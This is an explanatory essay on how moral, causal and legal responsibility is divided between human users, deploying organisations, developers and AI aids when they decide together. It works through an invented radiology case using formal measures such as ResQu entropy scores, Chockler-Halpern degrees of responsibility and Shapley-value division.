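# Dividing responsibility between people and AI systems when they decide together

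## Kinds of responsibility and the parties who share it

When a person makes a decision with the help of an AI system and someone is harmed, several parties may bear responsibility: the person who decided, the organisation that deployed the system, the company that built it and, on some views, the system itself. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have all tried to work out how this responsibility divides, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsibility". The problem arises wherever a person has the job of checking a machine's answer, including in hospitals, courtrooms, vehicles and warships.

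The running example is an invented case. A radiologist reads scans with an AI aid that marks each one as clear or suspicious. If she accepts its answer at once, the chance of an error is 10%. If she spends 60 seconds checking the scan herself, the chance falls to 4%. The clinic's schedule allows 20 seconds a scan, or 180 scans an hour, while full checks would limit her to 60. One afternoon the AI marks a scan as clear, she accepts the answer, and the patient turns out to have cancer.

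People who give different answers about who is responsible for the missed tumour need not disagree, because each is answering a different question. An engineer might say the AI system, because its wrong answer led to the miss. The head of the department might say the radiologist, because reading the scan was her job. The patient's sister might say the clinic, because nobody should give a doctor 20 seconds to look for a tumour. The patient's lawyer wants to know who has to pay.

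### Four meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these questions in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer discusses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, in the sense that it was his duty. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, in the sense that he caused it. He said the winter storms were responsible, which is the same causal sense, although a storm has no duties or legal liability. Courts found him legally responsible, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart also counts the mental capacity to answer for one's actions as a kind of responsibility, and the captain's doctors thought he had it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, take that capacity for granted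 in the people they discuss and treat moral and legal responsibility as separate kinds. The four kinds are then responsibility as duty, as cause, in law and in morality.

**Causal responsibility** is how far a party's action made a difference to the outcome. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. If a full check would have found this tumour, the AI's wrong answer and the radiologist's acceptance of it were together enough for the miss, but neither was enough alone, so both are causes. The 20-second schedule is also a cause if it helps to explain why she accepted the answer. The test identifies causes but does not rank them. Under this test, many innocent people also bear causal responsibility. If a slower and more suspicious colleague swapped shifts with the radiologist that morning,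 the swap was a cause of the miss, but the colleague bears only causal responsibility because she had no duty towards this patient, did nothing wrong and owes nothing.

**Role responsibility** is a duty that comes with a position. A radiologist on call overnight is responsible for reading any scans that arrive. If none arrive, she has caused no harm and there is nothing to blame or sue her for, but she still had that responsibility.

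Whether someone can meet a duty can depend on exactly what it covers. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that many roles make people responsible for results, and not only for trying. A captain, for example, is responsible for getting the ship safely to port. If the radiologist is responsible for reading every scan correctly, she will fall short on about 4 scans in 100 even when she does everything right. She can always meet a responsibility to look properly, provided she has the 60 seconds. Porter and colleagues also propose that a sensible duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the person's other duties. An instruction to check every scan fully, given with a 20-second schedule, does not meet the last two criteria.

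**Blameworthiness** is how far a party deserves moral criticism for the outcome. It depends mainly on whether the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered (the control condition) and whether they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts (the knowledge condition). Porter and colleagues add that the person must have fallen short of a moral duty or of a general standard of care for others.

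Moral responsibility is the hardest of the four kinds to find on its own. A retired radiologist, visiting a friend at the clinic, might glimpse the tumour on the screen and say nothing because of an old grudge against the patient. He holds no post there, and in most common-law jurisdictions a stranger has no general legal duty to rescue, but he plainly deserves blame. Whether he is also a cause of the missed diagnosis depends on whether silence can cause anything, which philosophers dispute. Porter and colleagues make causation a condition of moral responsibility, so on their account he is to blame for the outcome only if his silence counts as a cause.

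**Liability** is the legal duty to pay or accept punishment for a harm. A party can be liable without any other connection to the case. Suppose a hospital group merges with the clinic a year later and takes over its debts, including the patient's claim. The group has to pay, even though it neither caused the miss nor had any duty to the patient at the time, and nobody would blame it. A more common example is vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's negligence. Such a claim succeeds only if somebody broke a duty, but that person may not be the party who pays.

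Confusing these meanings causes practical problems. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that patient-safety investigators should avoid the word "cause" altogether because it is "strongly associated with blame and liability". They reply that causation is necessary but never sufficient for blame or liability, which seems right. An investigator who cannot write that the radiologist's quick acceptance helped cause the miss will also struggle to write that the schedule did. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* (2010) distinguishes six concepts, rather than the four used here, and uses the relations among the six to identify common sources of dispute.

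### The parties

The *user*, here the radiologist, is the person who acts on, approves or overrides the AI system's output. The *deployer*, here the clinic, is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the user's working conditions; it chose the 20 seconds. The *developer* is the organisation that builds the system. One company can be both developer and deployer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that a company which offers its own AI commercially to a mass of users takes on responsibility for that service as well as for having trained the model.

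Real accidents tend to involve all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The machine had software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, and poor follow-up on accident reports. One operator testified that she had got used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she missed the one that mattered. Her inattention was a user's failing, but she developed it by using an interface that the developers had designed badly. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to a harm the problem of many hands. Some also think computers can create a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems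 unfair to hold anyone responsible.

A deployer might try to claim such a gap because it never chose the particular output. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, and nobody at City Hall had programmed that answer. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to treat such systems roughly as medieval English law treated dogs. If a dog has a clear owner, that person answers for its bites without having chosen them. Under their proposal, the city would have to correct the chatbot's mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed.

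Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but they deny that it can have moral or legal duties, be blamed or be liable, because no legal system recognises it as a legal person and it cannot choose to act differently. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, however, between 9.5% and 39.6% of responses gave the AI system some share of the fault, depending on the scenario. It is not obvious what those shares mean. One juror who gave the system 20% said the figure was low because teaching the system was the deployer's job, which sounds more like a complaint about the deployer.

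### Three arrangements

How much the user can do depends on how the work is split between person and machine. Engineers have graded that split for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defined five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three arrangements are enough to show how the split affects responsibility.

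In the clinic, the AI advises the radiologist, who makes the decision. No report goes out until she signs it, so every missed cancer results partly from something she did.

Suppose instead that the AI files its own report after 20 seconds unless the user vetoes it. The AI's answer and the time available are the same as before, but the report now goes out if she does nothing, so her part in a missed cancer is an omission. The approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme has a different role, because in certain risky situations the AI can't act until the approver consents.

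The AI may instead act while the user monitors it. For example, the system files every report and the radiologist watches a log. In the purest version, Feng and colleagues' observer role, she can intervene only with an emergency off switch. Shutting the system down can protect future patients, but it doesn't let her correct the current patient's report.

The formal arrangement determines the user's role responsibility but not her causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, warn that putting a human into the loop does not guarantee a meaningful human contribution, particularly when the system is much more capable than the person. Lack of time can also prevent the person from contributing meaningfully. A radiologist who formally decides every case but accepts every answer the system gives changes no more reports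 than one who only monitors the system's log.

Four more terms describe what happens in those 20 seconds. *Time pressure* means having too little time to judge the case properly. *Deliberation* is the user's own weighing of the case before acting, beyond reading the AI's output. *Over-reliance* is following AI output when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence, which can lead users to act on wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term more widely, to cover trusting automation too little as well as too much. The radiologist over-relied on the AI, and automation bias is one possible explanation. If she would have caught the tumour given a full minute, the schedule may be the better explanation.

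### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

Several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, so blaming the clinic more does not require blaming the radiologist less. Another invented example shows why. The clinic's scanner has an alarm that sounds when an image is too blurred to read, and turning off either of two switches silences it. One morning two technicians, neither aware of the other, each turn off one switch because the noise annoys them. A blurred image goes through, and a patient's cancer is missed. If the first technician had acted alone, she would have been fully to blame. It is hard to see why her blame should be halved because a stranger did the same thing in the next room. The same is true of the second technician, so both are fully to blame.

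The example is more contested if each switch only halves the volume, so that it takes both to silence the alarm. The first technician's act then contributed to the harm but was not enough to cause it. Some philosophers conclude that she is less responsible than before, and others disagree. But even those who think her share is smaller don't have to attribute this to the second technician's guilt. Her position would be the same if a power surge, rather than the second technician, had tripped the second switch at the same moment. In their view, she would then be partly responsible and nobody would be responsible for the rest, so the total would be less than 100%.

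Likewise, in the case of the missed cancer, the clinic's guilt does not by itself reduce the radiologist's. Her lack of time to check may reduce her blame because it limited her control over the outcome, but it would do so equally if a flood of emergency patients, rather than a manager, had used up the time. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a dice-like device that does damage on one rare run of rolls, and suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility from the designer to the user. The word "shift" can hide the fact that each party's blame has its own basis. With a warning, the designer has behaved better and the user knows more, but the designer's blame may not fall by the same amount as the user's rises.

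Money is different because the patient's loss is a fixed sum. If it comes to £300,000, every pound the clinic does not pay must come from someone else or stay with the patient, so the percentages have to total 100. Where courts divide damages by fault, *Operational Agency* (2026) points to the factors in an American restatement of tort law for setting the percentages: the nature of each party's risky conduct and how strongly it connects to the harm. If a jury assigns 60% to the clinic and 40% to the radiologist, those percentages determine only how much each pays. The radiologist might deserve a great deal of moral blame or almost none.

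The two ways of counting conflict when someone assigns a share of responsibility to the AI system. A moral judgment that something was "20% the machine's fault" may be confused, but it costs nobody anything. If a £300,000 bill is divided the same way, there is no one to pay £60,000 of it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, when the system's share had to be reassigned, some of it went to the user or the victim.

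## Measuring the user's average contribution to decisions

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of how much the user influences decisions made with an automated system. The score runs from 0 to 1 and covers only causal responsibility. It depends on how well the user's action can be predicted from the AI's output.

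### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has zero. Entropy is calculated by multiplying each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding the results and changing the sign.

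Call the user's action X and the system's output Y. H(X) is the entropy of the user's actions for someone who cannot see the output, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains for someone who can. The score is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The score is 0 if the output always determines what the user does, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict what the user does.

Suppose the AI marks 50 of every 100 scans as suspicious, which is far too many for a real clinic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The radiologist follows the AI 90% of the time, whichever answer it gives, so she also calls 50 scans in 100 suspicious. To someone who can't see the AI's marks, her answers are as unpredictable as a fair coin, so H(X) is 1. Someone who can see the marks will predict her answer correctly 90% of the time, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 and gives her a score of 0.47. If she follows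 the AI 99% of the time, her score drops to about 0.08.

A user who overrides one in ten of the AI's answers scores 0.47, not 0.10, because a 10% chance of an override carries nearly half the uncertainty of a coin toss. It would be a mistake to tell a jury that this score makes her responsible for 47% of the damages.

The 2019 preprint in which Douer and Meyer report their experiments misprints the expansion of H(X|Y) as H(X,Y) minus H(X), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the action and the output taken together. The correct expansion, given in the 2018 paper, is H(X,Y) minus H(Y). The misprint doesn't affect the example above, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1. But if the AI flagged only 10% of scans and the radiologist labeled half of all scans suspicious at random, the misprinted formula would give her a contribution of 0.47 instead of 1.

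A score can be measured from a log of real decisions, or predicted from the abilities of the user and the system by assuming that the user is perfectly rational and knows how accurate the system is. The 2018 paper uses prediction for an autonomous weapon whose operator must tell targets from things that resemble them. It describes ability by *sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average target and the average lookalike as the observer perceives them. An observer with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing.

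When the weapon's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, the operator's predicted score fell below 0.2. When the two sensitivities were equal, the score was between 0.4 and 0.6 if both were high and between 0.6 and 0.8 if both were low, because a poor aid gives the operator little reason to change her mind. The score was the same whether she had to authorise each shot or could only abort it. By this measure, a radiologist who signs each report and one who can veto reports before they go out have equal causal responsibility, provided they would make the same choices. But the calculation leaves out time, and a veto that expires after 20 seconds may well lead to different choices.

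### Testing the predictions on students

In the first of their two experiments, Douer and Meyer had 60 students at Tel Aviv University act as factory quality inspectors. A rectangle appeared on a screen, and the student had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer, and four items in ten were defective. A red or green light showed an automated aid's answer. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

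The experimenters controlled how well the students could do the task by changing how much the two sets of lengths overlapped. Half the students saw rectangles that allowed a sensitivity of only 1.0, and the other half saw rectangles that allowed 2.3. Each student did 100 trials with a weak aid, which had a sensitivity of 1.0 and caught 69% of defects, and 100 with a strong aid, which had a sensitivity of 2.3 and caught 87%. The order varied between students. The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice.

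| User | Aid | Predicted score | Measured score | Sensitivity of user and aid together | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The large gap between rational and actual scores is in the second row. A rational student with poor information and a good aid would have followed the light nearly always and scored 12%, but the actual students scored 46%. Their extra involvement made the results worse. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the aid, while the aid alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light.

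Douer and Meyer traced this to overconfidence. An inspector should reject shorter rectangles when the light is red than when it is green, and the better the aid, the further apart the two cut-offs should be. For weak users with the strong aid, the ideal gap was 3.9 standard deviations, but theirs was 2.0. These users noticed that the strong aid was better than the other one but still gave its answers too little weight. This under-reliance raised their causal responsibility for the errors.

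Experiment 2 varied the aid's caution instead of its ability. Thirty students, all with the poor view of the rectangles, used two aids with the same sensitivity of 2.3. One was the strong aid from the first experiment. The other had a much lower threshold for raising the alarm, which would suit someone who considered a missed defect far worse than the students did. This cautious aid caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items, so its red light was right only about half the time. The model predicted that users would have to do much more of the sorting themselves with the cautious aid, and their measured score was 85%, against a prediction of 73%. With the strong aid it was 43% against a prediction of 12%, close to the result of the first experiment. So the user's causal share depends partly on a setting that the developer or deployer chooses. For example, if an AI aid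 marks most scans as suspicious, the radiologist still has to work out which ones show tumours, even if the underlying system is very capable.

Across the six combinations of user and aid in the two experiments, predicted and measured scores rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.98, but the predictions ranged from 12% to 87% while the measurements ranged only from 43% to 85%. The model ranks the situations well but badly underestimates how much weak users interfere with strong systems, which is the situation that matters most as AI systems improve.

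The students' own ratings of their contribution followed the same pattern as the measured scores. On a seven-point scale, weak users in the first experiment gave themselves 2.5 with the strong aid and 4.3 with the weak one. The questions covered topics such as how much they had relied on the aid, so the answers are little evidence of whether anyone would have felt guilty over a mistake. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed.

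Most participants were engineering undergraduates, and all got immediate feedback on every answer, which radiologists almost never get. Each rectangle also stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and judging one length in that time is much easier than reading a scan in 20 seconds.

### What a high or low score can mean

The measure gives the wrong result here if it is supposed to reflect a meaningful human role. A radiologist who ignores both the scan and the AI's mark and flips a coin for each patient scores 1. Her colleague, who reads every scan properly and rightly agrees with an excellent aid 99% of the time, scores 0.08.

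The problem is that the model doesn't account for random noise, so the formula attributes to the human all variation that the AI's output does not explain, whether it comes from expertise, carelessness or a coin flip. This is defensible as a statement about causes, since a user who flips a coin does determine the reports and the AI doesn't. The predicted scores are unaffected because they assume a rational user, who departs from the AI only when she has information worth acting on. The measured scores are affected, and some of the 46% measured for the weak students with the strong aid came from bad judgment.

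The score also doesn't depend on whether the overrides are right. A full check cuts the radiologist's error rate from 10% to 4%, which she could achieve by overriding 6 wrong answers in every 100. If the AI flags half the scans and her overrides are split evenly between flagged and unflagged scans, she scores 0.33. A colleague who overrides 6 correct answers in every 100 also scores 0.33, but with an error rate of 16%.

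Even on the purely causal reading, the formula fails for some unusual users. A radiologist who always reports the opposite of what the AI marked scores 0 because the AI's output predicts her reports perfectly, even though she contradicts it every time. A radiologist who calls every scan suspicious has no score, because her actions have zero entropy and the formula divides zero by zero. Both cases are unrealistic, but they show that the formula measures how independent the user's actions are of the AI's output, which is only a proxy for how much difference the user makes.

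The careful colleague who agrees with a good aid is the more serious case, because he is what most clinics want. He may have spotted the tumour himself before noticing that the AI had marked it too. ResQu credits the AI with everything that his actions and the AI's output have in common. Two papers use finer divisions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) separates what only the human contributes, what only the AI contributes, what either could have supplied alone, and what emerges only from the two together. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines an overlap coefficient, the fraction of the AI's cues that the human already has. When the overlap is near 1, even a very accurate AI may add little. Neither paper's measure is a responsibility score, but both could help to distinguish the colleague who saw the tumour from one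 who clicked "accept" without looking. This would require evidence of what each of them knew before seeing the AI's answer, which an ordinary log of outputs and actions doesn't contain.

### Averages and time

The score describes a pattern over many decisions and assumes that the pattern is stable. Suppose the radiologist follows the AI 80% of the time in the morning, when she is fresh, and 100% of the time in the afternoon. If she reads the same number of scans in each half of the day and the AI flags half of them each time, her score is 0.72 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon. Her score for the whole day is 0.47, which doesn't describe either half. Douer and Meyer recognise that learning and fatigue break the assumption, and suggest calculating the score repeatedly to see whether it settles. The missed cancer came in the afternoon, so a separate afternoon score would be more informative,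 but it would still be an average over all the afternoon's patients.

They also leave the time needed for a decision to future work, suggesting that a later version should account for how fast information reaches the user and how much of it a person can process in the time available. The current measure gives the same 0.08 to a radiologist who follows the AI 99% of the time because the clinic gives her 20 seconds and to one who has all morning but doesn't make the effort. The number may correctly describe each radiologist's causal role, but it doesn't help decide whether to blame the radiologist or the clinic.

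A different measure does account for how one party narrows another's options. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Siebert and colleagues, 2025) defines it for cars, robots and pedestrians that share a space. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, the measure compares the range of moves she could still make without a collision with the range she would have had if the robot had moved as expected. The robot scores 0.75 if it removes three quarters of that range, and 1 if it leaves her no safe move. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. The clinic's schedule also removes options, since it rules out a 60-second check. But the measure is defined for bodies moving through space, and to apply it to the clinic, someone would first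 have to work out what "as expected" means for a work schedule.

### Exposing a nominal role

The ResQu score is most useful before anything has gone wrong, when an organisation claims that a human is in charge. Douer and Meyer repeat an example of a weapons operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that only required human authorisation, but the operator's score is 0. More formal authority won't raise it unless she also gets information of her own and a reason to use it.

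A low score may come from rubber-stamping or from justified agreement, so it needs a further check. A clinic could mix in old scans that the AI is known to have misread and see whether the radiologist catches the errors. If she doesn't, her signature isn't protecting patients, and the clinic should stop telling them that it is.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor indicates that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty, but alerts are still right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about nine times in ten. At that accuracy, an alert that an operator suspects is false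 is still right 99.78% of the time. Climbing up to look inside an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one costs 5,040. Checking a doubtful alert therefore wastes about 748 shekels on average, while flushing the tank without checking wastes about 11. The best policy is always to press the button, and an operator who follows it scores 0.

The researchers then described to five members of staff a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the man bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed with the supervisor. Douer and Meyer (2020) also studied this gap between people who act and people who look on, in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. Answers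 from five people in one factory can't show how common the gap is.

Douer and colleagues treat the managers' view as a mistake, and it is mistaken about the operator's average influence. But in the story, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier and was just out of the room. The managers complained that the operator should have consulted him. The calculation compares pressing the button with climbing the ladder and leaves out a quick call to the supervisor, which might have taken very little effort. Whether this operator should have made the call depends on what he knew that morning and how busy he was, so we can't judge it from an average over thousands of alerts. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that a single event needs different measures. They propose one for how much of the information behind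 the decision came from the human, and another for how reasonable the action was given everything the human knew.

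## Dividing responsibility for a single bad outcome

The usual starting point for a single event, such as the missed tumour, is the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the clinic sends a patient home only if both the AI and the radiologist clear the scan. If either marks it as suspicious, the patient has a further test that would find any cancer. Both clear the scan of a patient who has a tumour, and the patient goes home. A different answer from either would have prevented this, so each error counts as a cause under the but-for test.

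Now suppose the clinic changes its procedure so that a clearance from either the AI or the radiologist is enough to send the patient home, and both wrongly clear the scan again. Without the AI's error, the radiologist's would still have sent the patient home, and vice versa. Neither error passes the but-for test, so it seems that neither caused the miss. The test fails in the same way for the two technicians who each turned off a switch that alone would have silenced the alarm.

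### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, repair the test by asking whether the outcome would have depended on the act if some other facts had been different. They then measure how different those facts would have to be. A party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on this party's act. A party whose act is not a cause at all scores 0.

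Their main example is a vote. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice mattered, so k is 5 and each of the eleven scores 1/6.

When the patient goes home only if both clear the scan, k is 0 for both the AI and the radiologist, and each scores 1. When either clearance is enough, one party's answer matters only if the other's changes first, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2 under the safer procedure, which requires both clearances, and to 11/6 in the unanimous vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

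Oddly, both scores are lower under the more dangerous procedure. Chockler and Halpern suggest that low scores can indicate a fault-tolerant system, in which no single component is critical. That is reassuring for a good outcome, such as a hospital keeping its power on, but for a missed tumour, low scores mean that no party could have prevented the miss alone. The clinic's decision to accept a single clearance also scores 1/2, because requiring both clearances would have caught the tumour if either the AI or the radiologist had been right.

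The order of events can matter too. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's would have smashed it a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Once the model records which rock hit, Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model allows an imagined case in which Billy throws accurately but still misses. Similarly, if the clinic sends patients home on the first clearance, and the AI clears a scan in one second, the radiologist's clearance at 20 seconds causes nothing, even though her reading was just as poor as it would have been if she had finished first.

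Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame* to account for what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of the marksmen knows which. The degree of responsibility is 1 for the man with the live bullet and 0 for the others. Each man's degree of blame is 1/10, the average of his possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely he thought each one was before he fired. Neither measure depends on what else he could have done, or what he would have lost by doing it.

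### How much the act raised the risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both of these. They start with the difference that the act made to the probability of harm, compared with an available alternative:

δ = max(0, P(harm if the person does a) − P(harm if the person does a′))

Here a is what the person did and a′ is the alternative. They then reduce this difference if the alternative was more costly:

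degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The function c gives the cost of each option, which can include time, effort, distress or danger. N is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. If there are several alternatives, the final score is the highest score among them.

Without a discount, the radiologist who accepts the AI's answer at once, instead of checking it fully, scores 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The discount would lower this score because checking takes time.

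Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate the discount with Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died. The difference in probability is 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame Bob. If dying counts as a loss of 99 units, Bob's score is 0.01 when N is 100 and 0.90 when N is 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is partly subjective and depends on the situation, so two people who agree on every fact about Bob can still give him very different scores.

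The alternative must also make the harm in question less likely. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't help five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 20%. Someone who doesn't pull it scores 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for each of the others.

The radiologist's score of 0.06 measures the risk she took, and it is the same for every scan she accepts without checking, including the 90 in 100 that turn out to be right. The patient whose cancer she missed will want to know whether a check would have found it. If checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, a check would prevent 6 of every 10 errors she makes by accepting without checking. So, given that an error has happened, there is a 60% chance that a check would have prevented it. Both figures are correct, but telling the patient that there is a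 6% chance that haste made a difference understates the importance of the clinic's conduct by a factor of ten.

### Dividing a group's blame

Comparing one person's options while holding everyone else's actions fixed works badly for groups. Suppose 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if 10 or more of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too. Each fisherman's choice hardly changes the probability that the fish die, so each gets a score near 0, even though together they killed the fish. A similar problem arises with 30 radiologists who each believe that one complaint about the schedule would achieve nothing.

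Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, assess the group's blame first. It depends on how much the group could have reduced the risk by coordinating, discounted by how hard coordinating would have been. For example, if no two fishermen in a group speak the same language, coordinating is so hard that even the group as a whole has little blame.

They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a formula from economics. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant to share a surplus fairly among the producers who had created it together. A party's share is the average amount it adds when it joins the group, taken over all the possible orders in which the parties could join one at a time.

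A full check requires the clinic to allow a longer slot and the radiologist to do a minute's work. Neither could have reduced the risk alone, but together they could have reduced it by 0.06. Whoever joins second therefore adds the whole 0.06. Ignoring costs, each gets 0.03, the average over the two possible orders.

Suppose the clinic could also have hired a second reader, who would have cut the error rate from 10% to 6% without any help from the radiologist, and that the rate would still have been 4% if both parties had done everything they could. The clinic lowers the rate by 0.04 if it joins first and by 0.06 if it joins second, an average of 0.05. The radiologist does not lower it if she joins first and lowers it by 0.02 if she joins second, an average of 0.01. Her share has fallen by two thirds because of something the clinic could have done, although her conduct and options have not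 changed.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the shares are for. Friedenberg and Halpern choose the Shapley value because it is the only rule that meets three conditions. The members' shares must add up to the group's blame, renaming the members must make no difference, and a member who contributes more to every possible group must not get less blame. The argument that two people can each be fully to blame for one harm conflicts with the first condition. If the two technicians could easily have coordinated, the group's blame for silencing the alarm is 1, and the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge a related objection from the philosopher Cooper, who compared some groups to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient has a definite share of it.

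The formula is more convincing for dividing money, where the shares do have to add up to the total. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied it to lawsuits in which the damage from each act depended on earlier acts and found that the results fitted some existing case law.

People who did their own part properly can also bear some of the group's blame. In Friedenberg and Halpern's longest example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Five vote no, mostly for private advantage, and the bill fails. A member who voted no, and who had thought each colleague 60% likely to vote yes, gets a blame score of about 0.073. If she would have given up only a quarter as much by changing her vote, her score is 0.120. A member who voted yes, with the same beliefs and as much to lose as the first, still scores 0.022, because she could have put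 pressure on her colleagues. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who checks all her own scans fully but never objects to the schedule may deserve a little blame for what her colleagues miss.

### Chance and sequences of decisions

Some risk would remain even if everyone did their best, and a method that must distribute the whole harm has to assign that risk to somebody. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by distributing only the avoidable part, though they don't claim to measure moral responsibility. Two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow and crash because neither brakes. If the first had braked, it would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop. For the second, the chance was 60%. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. That leaves 0.88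 to divide, and the Shapley value gives 0.64 to the first vehicle and 0.24 to the second. The first vehicle gets more because it had better grip, so braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash. In the clinic, the corresponding total is again 0.06, and nobody is responsible for the 4% risk that would remain after a full check.

A stricter test would excuse the radiologist entirely. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts someone as responsible only if they could have taken an action guaranteed to prevent the outcome, whatever anyone else did. A check that still fails 4% of the time doesn't meet that standard. Few actions in medicine do, so this test would produce responsibility gaps in many ordinary cases where a doctor was plainly careless.

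Most treatment also involves more than one decision. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis over a series of steps. In one run where the treatment failed, the clinician had followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If she had overridden it and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

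An override at step 10 would also have changed what the clinician and the AI did afterwards, so the decision at step 10 was not by itself 82% of the problem. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6% of the override's effect to the better decisions that would have followed it and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. They use the Shapley value to divide the 45.6% between the clinician and the AI.

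These figures come from a simulator whose workings the researchers knew. With a real patient, different causal models can fit the same medical records but give different answers about what would have happened after an override. Triantafyllou and colleagues have to add assumptions about the model's random factors to get a single answer, and a lawyer could reasonably challenge those assumptions.

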